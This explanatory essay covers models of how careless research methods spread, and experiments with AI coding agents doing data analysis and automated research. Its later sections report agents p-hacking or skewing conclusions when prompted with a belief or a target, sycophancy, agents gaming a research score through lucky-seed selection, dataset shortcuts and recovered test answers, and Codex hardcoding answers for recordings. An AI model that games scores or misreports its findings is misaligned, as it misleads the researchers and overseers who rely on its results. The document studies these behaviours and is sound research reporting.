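Smaldino and McElreath started every laboratory with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. When they let only power change, it rose until laboratories declared every hypothesis true. They call this case unrealistic because no real research group would get away with it. When they instead fixed power at 0.8 and let effort change, effort fell and false findings came to dominate the literature.

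The decline starts with differences too small to notice. Lowering effort from 75 to 74 gives a laboratory only about 0.6% more papers, but this makes it slightly more likely to be copied. The advantage grows as effort falls, and going from 2 to 1 raises output by 22%.

Careless laboratories get 5.4 times as many positive results per study as careful ones, and they run 1.6 times as many studies. Smaldino and McElreath expect the result to hold with only one of these advantages. If journals published everything, for example, careless laboratories would still publish 1.6 times as much.

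### Why punishing failed replications didn't help

Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat published studies, but effort still collapsed. Journals accepted every replication, whatever its result, and each earned half a point for the laboratory that ran it. The original laboratory gained a tenth of a point if the replication succeeded and lost 100 points if it failed.

Part of that result came from a programming error. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kohrt rebuilt the model from its written description and found that the laboratories evolved differently. The original program ignored each laboratory's own tendency to replicate, so that tendency could not affect the laboratory's success. In the corrected version, laboratories first switched almost entirely to replication. This makes sense because a replication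 reliably earned half a point, while a careful study of a new hypothesis earned an eighth on average.

But since journals accepted replications regardless of the result, the laboratories that did them fastest gained the most, and effort fell. Eventually new hypotheses produced positive results so often that testing them brought greater rewards than replication. Ignoring penalties, this happens when effort falls to about 3.6, where half of all new studies are positive. Laboratories then went back to testing new hypotheses, and the false-positive rate ended at 67%, about the same as in the original. Smaldino and McElreath published a correction in 2023, and their conclusion stands.

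Forcing laboratories to spend a quarter or half of their studies on replication slowed the decline but didn't stop it, because some careless laboratories were lucky enough to avoid failed replications. Suppose careful laboratories publish eight papers each and careless ones publish 20, and each paper has a 2% chance of failing a replication if careful and 5% if careless. With a penalty of 100 points per failure, careful laboratories average −8 points and careless ones −80.

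Yet 36% of the careless laboratories escape every penalty and finish with 20 points, more than any careful laboratory can earn. If five of the ten candidates for copying are careless, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them escaped every penalty, and the simulation will then copy one that did. Smaldino and McElreath found the same pattern when they compared careful and careless laboratories without evolution. With enough replication, the careful ones could do better on average, but careless ones had the highest scores.

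Penalties might therefore work better if universities judged a method by the average record of everyone who uses it. But a hiring committee sees only individual candidates and wants the best one.

### Sixty years of small studies

Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of this process in real science. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect (0.2 standard deviations) was only 24%. It had not increased over time, although the psychologist Jacob Cohen warned about low power in 1962 and many others repeated the warning.

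This fits the idea that selection favours small, cheap studies, but tight budgets or misunderstandings of statistics could also keep studies small. It also doesn't test the simulation directly, because W in the model is not statistical power. Smaldino and McElreath call the evidence persuasive but not conclusive.

Power has risen since then, at least in psychology. Schneck (2023), in *Are most published research findings false?*, estimated it from 35,515 papers published between 1975 and 2017. Average power for small effects was 23.3%, but it rose after 2010, to 30.9% in 2017. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* covers 240,355 articles from 2004 to 2024 and reports that typical p-values became markedly stronger in every branch of psychology. Researchers also explain their sample sizes more often. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evolution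 of Power Analysis Practices*, the share of sampled articles reporting a power calculation rose from 10% in 2015 and 2016 to 30% in 2020 and 2021.

Competition for jobs had hardly eased. Newly hired evolutionary biologists at CNRS, the French national research agency, averaged 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. If selection for long publication lists were the only influence on methods, they should not have improved. But real scientists, unlike the simulated ones, can read a criticism and recruit more participants. Some journals also began to require a justification of the sample size, which changes what gets published and so what selection favours.

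The model's timescale is another problem for treating it as a history of science. The simulation ran for a million time steps, or about 10,000 laboratory lifetimes, but only a few academic generations have passed since 1960. This comparison is loose because a time step has no fixed length and the size of the random changes is arbitrary. Still, copying from teacher to student alone looks too slow to have caused much of the damage. Smaldino and McElreath expect the process to go faster when scientists also imitate successful rivals.

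### A scientist who calculates

*Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions* (Higginson and Munafò, 2016) makes nearly the opposite assumption, that an imaginary scientist finds the strategy that is best for a career and follows it. The scientist must decide how to divide a fixed budget between testing new hypotheses and confirming earlier findings, and how large to make each new study. Journals publish tests of new hypotheses only if the results are statistically significant. Each extra paper adds less to the scientist's career than the one before, but new findings earn a bonus.

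With realistic numbers, the best strategy was to spend most of the budget on studies of new hypotheses, each with a power of only 10% to 40%. About half of the published findings would then be wrong.

A rough calculation shows why small studies are advantageous. As in their model, suppose 2,000 units of resources are available, each study uses 20 units plus one per participant, and a fifth of new hypotheses are true. Suppose also that real effects are about 0.43 standard deviations, which matches the correlation they assumed.

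| Participants per group | Studies | True findings | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 11 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

The small studies produce 3.6 significant findings and the large ones 2.2, but the extra findings are all false. Journals in the model also prefer larger samples, which narrows the gap to about 2.5 papers versus 2.1. Higginson and Munafò calculated that the best sample size would quadruple if false positives didn't help a researcher's career.

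This scientist stops cutting at some point, because very small studies miss too many real effects and journals reject more of them. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, effort falls until it reaches the minimum the program allows.

The two models also differ on whether job security would help. A permanent job might lead the calculating scientist to run larger studies, but blind copying would continue as long as universities hired the people with the most papers. The lower rate of p-hacking among tenured economists fits the calculating-scientist model better. Both models predict small studies, so data on statistical power can't distinguish between them.

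Changing the incentives had mixed effects in Higginson and Munafò's model. When employers counted more of a scientist's papers and gave less weight to novelty, the scientist did much more work to confirm earlier findings, but the new studies stayed nearly as small. Stricter sample-size requirements from journals raised statistical power, although very strict ones stopped research on new hypotheses.

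### When good methods can win

In the original simulation, effort only reduces false positives, which is exactly what hurts a laboratory's output. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, added a benefit. Laboratories that put in more effort also choose better hypotheses, for example by working out a theory or reading the earlier literature. The share of their hypotheses that are true is:

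(b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) ÷ e

Here b₀ is the share for a laboratory that makes no effort, and b₁ is the highest share that effort can produce. With b₀ at 1% and b₁ at 25%, an effort of 2 already gives 13%, and an effort of 10 gives 22.6%.

The model was run in three versions. When only weak hypotheses were available, with 1% of them true, effort collapsed as before. Effort also collapsed when every laboratory had strong hypotheses, with 25% of them true, without having to work for them. But when laboratories had to work to find the strong hypotheses, effort rose and false positives stayed rare.

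A careful laboratory needs good hypotheses to get positive results. With a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%, about 24% of its studies will be positive if a quarter of its hypotheses are true, but only about 6% if one in a hundred is. A laboratory that gets slightly lazier picks worse hypotheses, still rejects most of them, and so publishes less. If good hypotheses take no effort to find, getting lazier does not reduce how much it publishes.

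The careless state remained stable too, so whether good methods won depended on where the population started. With these hypotheses and no replication, the careful state was stable only if careful work could hold false positives to about 8% or less. Better theory made up for somewhat weaker methods, and so did replication. Adding replication could succeed where theory alone was not enough, but replication without theory still failed.

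Stewart and Plotkin's careful state also depends on methods changing in small steps. In their equations, a laboratory that abandons all standards at once declares every hypothesis true, publishes every study, and easily outcompetes careful rivals, who get positive results from a quarter of their studies. The simulated laboratories never change that much at once because each copy differs only slightly from its parent, but a person who sets out to game the system could.

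### Changing what gets published and funded

*Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) tested reforms that journals and funders could make without waiting for universities to change how they hire. In this version of the model, careful work is no slower than careless work, so careless laboratories gain only from their false positives.

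Publishing negative results removes that gain only if journals publish them about as often as positive ones. Suppose journals accept 90% of negative results. Out of 100 studies, a laboratory with a false-positive rate of 5% publishes about 91, and one with a rate of 67% publishes about 97. Selection can act on even that small lead. In the original model, careless work is also faster, so it would keep an advantage even if journals published every result.

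Better peer review had a similar limit. If reviewers catch 90% of false findings and journals publish no negative results, the careful laboratory publishes 8.5 papers per 100 studies and the careless one publishes 14. The share of the careless laboratory's papers that are true rises from 12% to 57%, but that laboratory still publishes more, so its methods still spread. Smaldino and colleagues found across many settings that the literature improved much more than the laboratories that produced it. If reviewers became less strict, more of the false findings produced by these poor methods would be published.

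Funding had a larger effect. Awarding grants at random worked no better in the long run than giving them to the laboratories with the most papers, because universities still hired by paper count. Giving grants to the laboratory with the fewest false positives kept methods good, especially when grants were small and laboratories had to qualify often. Even a lottery that excluded only laboratories with false-positive rates above 30% cut the share of false findings by 60% in many cases.

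Real funders can't look up a laboratory's false-positive rate, so they would have to judge rigour from signs such as shared data or registered plans. Smaldino and colleagues warn that applicants might learn to game an automated assessment.

### Would it work without people?

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, points matter only because the simulation copies the laboratories that have the most. The equations include no term for salary or ambition. In universities, the copying happens through hiring, but software could go through the same process. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a program that searches health records for links between diet and disease. Every hour, the developer deletes one version and replaces it with a slightly altered copy of whichever version has reported the largest number of significant links.

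| What the result needs | When it holds for software |
|---|---|
| Methods vary, and copies inherit them | The developer copies altered versions instead of restarting from the same original |
| Careless work scores higher | The score counts positive findings, or findings per hour of computing |
| Scoring misses many false findings | Nobody checks enough of the findings on new data |
| High scorers replace low scorers | The developer keeps the best versions |

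The second and third conditions are easier to remove in software than in universities. The developer can give a negative result the same score as a positive one, or hold back some of the health records and test every reported link on them. Journals and universities would have to agree on such a change and then wait years for it to work.

The checking may also be automated, and then it can get worse along with the research. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models authors who choose between work designed to get accepted and riskier exploratory work, and reviewers who choose between careful and superficial checks. Humans or machines can play either role, and practices that bring greater rewards spread. Low-effort papers designed to get accepted add to the reviewers' workload, which makes superficial checks more attractive, and superficial checks in turn reward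 such papers. As in Stewart and Plotkin's model, a good state and a bad one can both be stable. Temporary support for careful reviewing can have a lasting effect if it pushes the community past the tipping point. Liu and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, so the model doesn't predict how close any real field is to that point.

Two limits on this process among people may not apply to software. Ten thousand generations of laboratories would take longer than science has existed, but a computer can copy and score programs in minutes. A new version of a program also need not resemble the old one. An AI agent that rewrites its whole method between attempts and keeps whichever attempt scores highest could jump to declaring everything true, a leap that Stewart and Plotkin's laboratories never made.

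## AI agents as data analysts: does p-hacking recur without a career?

A coding agent is a language model that can write programs, run them and use the output to decide what to try next. The experiments below mostly use Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Given a dataset and a question, either can choose the variables, fit the models and write a report within minutes. These agents face the same choices as a human analyst but have no academic career to advance.

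If AI agents p-hack without having careers, then p-hacking doesn't require one. But agents are an imperfect test of this, because people write their instructions and their underlying models learned from human writing.

### Asking for a significant result

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested this directly in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026). They gave two agents the data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. They varied how the prompt described the research and how hard it pushed for a significant result across 640 runs.

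*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes two AI agents whose estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts. When a user asked outright for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. But both complied when the prompt presented the search for such results as a legitimate part of reporting. They tried one specification after another, and their estimates grew.

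The estimates grew most where the research design left the most choices open. Brodeur and colleagues similarly found that results in economics journals bunched more with some methods than with others, but that could reflect differences between the economists who use each method. Here the same two agents analysed all four studies, so differences between researchers can't explain the pattern, although four studies is a small number.

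The refusals suggest that the agents recognised p-hacking more by how it was described than by what it involved. People do this too. Brian Wansink, the food researcher, insisted that his searches through the pizza data were not p-hacking.

Balani and Panda ran an experiment on a simpler task, in which a model received a finished summary of results and only had to explain it. They combined four kinds of result with four instructions and collected 480 responses. A second language model compared each response with the correct interpretation. With a neutral instruction, only one of 120 responses was factually wrong.

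When told to be as critical as possible, the model cast unwarranted doubt on a clear, genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses. When told to look hard for signs of significance in a study too small to show whether there was an effect, it was wrong in all 30 responses, usually because it declared that there was none. Pressure to find something therefore made the model overconfident, but usually did not lead it to report a false discovery.

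The model's errors don't seem to come from a preference for significant results, since the instruction to find fault impaired the responses about as much as the instruction to find significance. The errors also depended on the data. When the apparent effect came from a confounding factor visible in the summary, none of the 120 responses misstated it, whatever the instruction.

### Agents with opinions about immigration

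A user may also reveal a preference without asking for a particular result. In one experiment, dozens of human research teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Teams with anti-immigration views tended to find that it does, and teams with pro-immigration views tended to find the opposite.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) repeated this with agents in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They told 20 copies of Claude Code that they were scientists who wanted tougher immigration laws, and another 20 that they were scientists who wanted looser ones. All 40 had the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously. Each agent fitted ten specifications, looked at the results, fitted ten more, and continued until it had 100. It then chose one as its main finding.

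Among 42 human teams, the average estimates of the two camps differed by 0.028, which means they disagreed by 2.8 percentage points about how much support for welfare changes for each percentage point added to immigrants' share of the population. The agents' gap was 0.020, or 72% of the human one. The agents differed more than the humans in statistical significance, with average z-statistics 5.7 apart, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

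The agents might have been responding to something real in the data that each side interpreted differently. To check, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The gap between the two sides shrank to 0.008 but did not disappear, and in the shuffled data it could only have come from the analyses each side chose.

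Opposing beliefs also produced opposing results on whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. Miao and colleagues found a similar gap when they tried Codex on the immigration question.

### Where the bias came in

Researchers who study human analysts usually see only the finished report. But the agents logged every specification, so Miao and colleagues could track how the gap developed.

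In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results. The gap then widened as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and widened again when the agents picked their main finding. Miao and colleagues call the first step exploration and the second selection. Suppose both sides start with an average estimate of 0, reach averages of +1 and −1 in the tenth round, and report +3 and −3. Exploration then accounts for 2 points of the final 6-point gap, and selection for the other 4. In the experiment, both contributed substantially on all four questions.

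In the logs, two agents ran nearly the same simple regression and got a small negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and added a control for them. Either response is defensible, but each agent questioned the estimate only if it had reason to dislike it.

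The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Specifications based on the share of residents born abroad usually gave negative results, while those based on recent arrivals usually gave positive ones. Pro-immigration agents chose the recent-arrivals measure more often and the foreign-born share less often.

A reader would have had trouble finding fault with most of the finished analyses. A different AI system reviewed all 160 main findings for serious methodological errors and passed 137 (86%). Three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics were assigned to each of 40 findings, and a majority passed 31 of them. The human reviewers often disagreed, so their pass rate is rough. The two sides' analyses did not fail the AI review at significantly different rates. Reviewers saw one specification and could not know about the other 99, which is the problem Gelman and Loken described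 in human research.

Nobody told these agents to p-hack, but their instructions required them to run 100 analyses and report one. The agents therefore did not have to decide to search, and the beliefs determined which direction of result the search favored.

### A measure of how unusual an analysis is

Miao and colleagues used the same logs to propose a new statistic, the m-value (short for "multiverse value"). It is like a p-value, except that it involves imagining other analyses of the same data instead of new data under the same analysis.

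To calculate it for the immigration question, they pooled the specifications from the two opposing groups of agents and a third group with no stated belief. Of about 6,000 specifications, 4,392 passed the quality checks and the AI review. For a reported result t, the m-value is:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result of t or less) and (share with a result of t or more)

One human analysis from an anti-immigration team had a z-statistic of −12.2. Its p-value is practically zero, so the result would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the analysis was right. But its m-value was 0.03, which means that only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses, or roughly 66 of the 4,392, had a z-statistic that low.

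If human teams reported analyses typical of this collection, about 5% of their m-values would be below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5% of 897 human results. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams.

Faulty standard errors are another possible explanation, because a review had repaired them in the agents' analyses, while the human z-statistics were taken as reported. The survey covers about 152,000 people, but the immigration figures vary only by country and year. A team that treated all these people as independent observations would get a standard error that was much too small and a huge z-statistic, even if it ran only one analysis.

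An unusual analysis can also be the best one. A specialist might know that a particular survey question was badly translated in three countries and drop those countries, which few agents would think to do. And if most of the agents share a mistake, an analysis that repeats it will have an m-value that raises no concern. The m-value also depends on which agents and prompts produced the comparison set, though Miao and colleagues got very similar m-values when they rebuilt the set with Codex.

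### When the estimates stay put

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration question and got a different result. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each under three kinds of instruction. One was neutral, one told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, and one told it to select the defensible results that best fitted that hypothesis. At the end of each run, the agent had to conclude whether the evidence supported the hypothesis.

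| Instruction | Claude Code runs reporting support | Codex runs reporting support |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Confirm the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief had no detectable effect on the estimates. The average effect went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both Claude Code and Codex. Human teams with neutral views averaged −0.001, and those with anti-immigration views averaged −0.013. The belief may have raised the number of supportive conclusions slightly, but 20 runs are too few to tell.

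The instruction to confirm raised the share of Claude Code's conclusions that supported the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, while its estimates changed much less. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Codex's conclusions and estimates barely changed.

So Claude Code's work was misleading mainly in its conclusion, for readers who looked no further. This isn't quite p-hacking, because the agent still produced a table of its estimates, where a reader could see that most were not significant. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from its willingness to be guided by it. Claude Code seems to have had the ability but, under this instruction, lacked the willingness.

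Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change to the rules that Claude Code set for itself. Under the neutral instruction, 11 of its 20 plans contained an explicit rule for when to count the hypothesis as supported, such as when at least four of the six outcomes showed a significant negative effect. Under the instruction to confirm, only eight of 20 did, and at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule reported support.

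The reported figures suggest that missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Of the 20 runs, 18 reported support, so at least six of the eight with a rule must have done so, compared with none of the 11 under the neutral instruction. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule written in advance. Claude Code seems to have omitted the rule in some runs and ignored it in others, much as human researchers depart from their preregistered plans.

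Human analysts can also reach conclusions that only loosely follow their estimates. In the original experiment with 73 teams, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in teams' conclusions.

### Why a belief mattered in one experiment and not the other

The two experiments shared a question and a source of data, but they gave the agents very different room to act on a belief.

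| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent chose its analyses | In ten rounds, after seeing earlier results | In a plan written before any analysis |
| What counted as its estimate | One specification chosen from 100 | The average of all the specifications it ran |
| What the researchers compared | Two opposing beliefs | A belief and no belief |
| How often the prompt mentioned the belief | At the start and before every round | At the start |

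Averaging over every specification removes selection by design, so if an agent ran 50 analyses and would have reported only the most negative, the average would hide that. Planning before seeing any results should also limit exploration. The prompt in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment also told agents to carry out the plan as written and not to tune the results.

The plan constrained Claude Code only loosely. It ran about 2.6 times as many specifications as it had planned, so it had plenty of opportunity to look for negative estimates, but apparently didn't take it. The human teams had also registered designs, and their estimates still leaned toward their views. I suspect that the wording of the prompts matters at least as much as the plan. Miao and colleagues' prompts came closer to assigning the agent a role than to mentioning an opinion. They described a scientist who approaches data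 from a political perspective and trusts their own judgement about which findings are credible, then reminded the agent of that perspective ten times.

Comparing two opposing beliefs also produces a larger gap than comparing one belief with none. The agents ran on different models, so some of the difference in results may come from how the companies trained them. Running Miao and colleagues' prompts under Alizadeh and colleagues' rules would show which of these differences matters.

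### Learned from people

In both experiments that used a neutral instruction, agents mostly reported weak results as weak. That could mean that an analyst without a career has no tendency to p-hack. But Alizadeh and colleagues' prompt said that an earlier study had found no general effect and asked the agent to test whether that finding held up, so the agent could have been agreeing with the earlier study.

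The results under pressure are just as hard to interpret, because these agents learned their habits from people who do have careers. A language model first learns by predicting text, including many journal articles. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) examined about 100,000 political science articles from 2010 to 2024. Among those that used statistics, fewer than 2% reported only null findings in their abstracts, while more than 90% highlighted significant ones. A model could learn from these articles that a paper normally reports a significant result, even if nobody rewarded the model for finding one.

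Companies then train their models on people's ratings of the answers. This seems to encourage sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and Korbak (2023) found that AI assistants often wrongly admitted to mistakes when a user questioned them, gave biased feedback and repeated the user's errors. Balani and Panda note that this work traced part of the problem to ratings that favoured agreement over correctness.

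Those ratings measure people's approval, which is a proxy for the quality of the answer. If training on approval makes a model skew its analysis toward what the user wants, then a rewarded measure has distorted research even though the researcher has no career. But the measure is approval, not statistical significance, so a user who wanted a null result would presumably get one, as Balani and Panda's critical instruction suggests.

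Seeing a published result can also bias an agent. In separate work on reproducing social science findings, Alizadeh et al. gave agents the original paper along with the materials for repeating its analysis. With the paper, the agents did slightly better overall, but it biased them on tasks where reproduction was impossible.

Miao and colleagues' logs suggest that the agents found convenient specifications by searching, rather than by copying the ones partisan researchers use. If they had simply copied them, the gap should have appeared in the first round, before the agents had any results to react to, but it was close to zero. The gap also opened up on the shuffled data, where an agent could not have learned from published articles which specification would produce the answer that fit its assigned views. The willingness to prefer convenient specifications may still have come from people,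 since the prompts asked the agents to play scientists with strong views, and models are trained on plenty of text about how such scientists behave.

Learning from people can also discourage p-hacking. The agents that refused to p-hack in Asher and colleagues' experiment presumably learned from people that it is misconduct. An agent that had never read a human paper might not favor significant results, but it would not refuse to p-hack either.

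This problem persists without a user. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, at the Social Catalyst Lab, uses agents to write whole economics papers without human guidance, estimating policy effects from real data. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) features economist Scott Cunningham's analysis of 651 of these papers. He examines whether the agents p-hack and what they think people expect a paper to sound like.

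If papers by AI agents show an excess of results just past the significance threshold, the agents may have searched for significance, or they may have imitated a literature in which such results are common. The absence of an excess wouldn't rule out p-hacking, because some p-hacking doesn't produce one. But anyone who keeps the agents' logs can count the specifications they tried instead of inferring p-hacking from the z-statistics.

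In the experiments with the largest shifts, a person had told the agent what to believe or what to find. People who use agents for research often have careers to protect. An assistant professor who needs a significant result before a tenure decision can pass that pressure on in one sentence, and the agent will keep running analyses. Four of Miao and colleagues' agents, working one after another, would take about an hour to match the 400 analyses that Wansink's collaborator ran. A cleaner test of what a rewarded measure does by itself would give agents a score to raise without telling them what a user believes or wants to find.

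### Robustness checks at two cents each

A robustness check repeats an analysis with one choice changed, such as leaving out the largest country, to see whether the result still holds. Papers in economics and political science often include many. When each check took a person hours or days, a long list of successful ones was fairly good evidence, because few researchers had time to run hundreds and report only the ones that worked.

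Miao and colleagues' agents produced specifications for about 1.6 cents each. Of the 4,392 that passed review, 71% gave a negative estimate and around 1,270 did not. An author who wanted to argue that immigration increases support for welfare could fill an appendix with positive estimates from reviewer-approved analyses, and an author arguing the opposite would have even more estimates to choose from.

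Stricter standards don't help much when searching is this cheap. If a journal lowered its significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001, a researcher studying an effect that doesn't exist would need about 1,000 independent tests, instead of 20, to expect one false positive. At 1.6 cents each, those tests would cost $16. Tests on the same data are not independent, so the search might take longer or fail, but money would seldom be the obstacle. The post *editorial screening when science is cheap* makes the same argument with a mathematical model, in which researchers search harder when the journal raises its standard, and the share of false discoveries stays the same.

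In that model, making researchers disclose more of their results does help. A small selection of results looks the same to an editor whether it comes from a careful researcher or a p-hacker. Agents make fuller disclosure practical, since they can save every specification they try. A journal could ask for the complete log or commission its own set of analyses, which cost about $100 for the immigration question.

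Even a complete log of an agent's analysis has to come from someone the journal trusts. An author could run the agent five times and submit only the log of the run with the result they liked best, or tell the agent in advance which choices to vary. Checks that the journal runs itself would therefore be more credible than checks the author supplies, even if both use the same software.

Hundreds of specifications can also be hard to learn from. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes having Claude Code reproduce the results of an earlier study from its data and then run many alternative analyses. The study examined how people label images when they can see how uncertain a computer's prediction is. According to the post, it is unclear what anyone should conclude from such a "glorified robustness analysis",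 and nuance may be lost.

Counting the specifications that agree is a poor solution. On the immigration question, results using the foreign-born share and results using recent arrivals mostly pointed in opposite directions. If agents happen to try one measure twice as often as the other, the majority will reflect that habit. Somebody still has to decide which measure fits the theory, and that decision takes as much work as it did before.

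## AI agents scored on a research metric: Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents tried to raise a research score, with no user whose views they could flatter. The agents raised the score much further than two human researchers had. They also found several ways to raise it without making progress on the problem, none of which the experimenters had foreseen.

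### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak AI model teach a strong one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used a teacher with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) and a student with four billion. The teacher read pairs of chatbot replies and labelled the one it predicted people would prefer. Its labels were better than chance but far from reliable, and the student had to learn from them without learning their mistakes.

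The score, called the performance gap recovered or PGR, is:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy the student reaches with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% recovers 15 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.75, and a method that leaves the student at 60% scores 0.

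Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23, which would be an accuracy of 64.6% in the example. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and they shared findings on a forum. After 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000, their best PGR was 0.97, or 79.4% in the example.

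The comparison is uneven because the agents worked many more hours and could invent methods, while the people tuned existing ones. The agents could also send predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge made their test data more like practice data.

### Lucky seeds and other shortcuts

Training a model involves chance, for example in the order of the training examples. A random seed is a number that fixes these chance elements, so running the same method with two seeds produces two slightly different models. In the most extreme case Wen and colleagues describe, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one with the highest score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

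Suppose a method has an average PGR of 0.50, and chance typically moves the score by 0.05 in either direction. The best of 20 seeds will score about 0.59. An agent that reports 0.59 is describing a real run, but anyone who tries the method once should expect 0.50.

Picking a favorable seed is very close to p-hacking, but it is harder to defend. A psychologist who discards slow reaction times can argue that the cutoff was sensible, but nobody can argue that one seed suits the question better than another. It may also be harder to detect from published results. PGR has no significance threshold, so every extra seed is worth trying and the results don't bunch at any particular value.

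Using many seeds is fine if the result doesn't depend on picking one. Another of the agents' methods trained 16 models with different seeds, dropped the most extreme predictions, and combined the rest, scoring 0.93. Someone who repeats that method should get a similar score.

Agents also exploited patterns in the data. Besides the chat data, the team had built a mathematics test and a programming test, in which the student judges whether a solution is correct. They had tried to remove anything an agent could exploit, for example by including equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. But on the mathematics test, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. Several language models had written the programs, and an agent worked out how to group the programs by model and found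 which groups were more often correct. Agents also wrote tests for the programs and ran those tests.

That last solution shows nothing about how to learn from an unreliable teacher, which is what the score was supposed to measure. It might still satisfy someone who only wanted to know which programs worked.

Some agents also used the scoring system to recover correct answers to test questions.

Wen and colleagues patched the environment when they found these hacks, and the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully but still used the same tricks.

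These tricks don't account for the score of 0.97. The team ran the main experiment on the chat data because it was the hardest to hack, and *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, says that the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries. The winning score may still be partly due to luck, since the agents tried so many things against the same test.

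### What a held-out test catches

A held-out test evaluates a method on data that the researcher or agent could not use or query while developing it. It exposes seed selection because if the model from the lucky seed only happened to suit the old questions, its score on new ones will fall back toward 0.50. It also exposes the use of recovered answers, since answers to the old questions don't help with new ones.

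Methods that exploit a pattern in the data are harder to catch, because new data may contain the same pattern. Wen and colleagues set aside more difficult mathematics and programming questions for testing, and these methods did well on those too.

| How the agent raised the score | New questions from a similar source | A different kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a lucky seed | Score falls | Score falls |
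| Recovering test answers | Score falls | Score falls |
| Picking the most common answer | Score may hold up | Score falls unless common answers are also right there |
| Running the programs | Score holds up | Impossible if there is nothing to run |

The team therefore took two methods that agents had developed on the chat data and applied them to mathematics and programming, adjusting only their settings. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which is hard to explain by luck on the chat test. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on programming. This second method relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

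In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, run with the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models, one of the agents' methods produced an improvement of half a point, which is within the range of chance. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but according to the full report it had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have had such a trial. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted the method too crudely. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop them.

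Knowing about a held-out test can also change what agents do. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex to write software that identifies which verses of the Quran someone has recited. At first the agents could see their scores on the same recordings that would decide the result. Codex's error score was about a tenth of Claude Code's, largely because Codex had written the answers for particular recordings into its program. It did this in all three of its runs, while Claude Code did it in none.

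In a second round, the researchers hid some of the recordings, told the agents they had done so, stopped showing correct answers in the error reports and kept the runs separate from one another. Codex stopped memorising and identified and divided verses in the hidden recordings slightly better than Claude Code did, so the agent that had cheated more was also capable of the better honest solution. The researchers made all four changes at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the hidden recordings alone.

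### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's next study, in August 2026, made held-out tests part of the design. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, including deception, sycophancy and complying with prompts designed to get around safety rules. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours.

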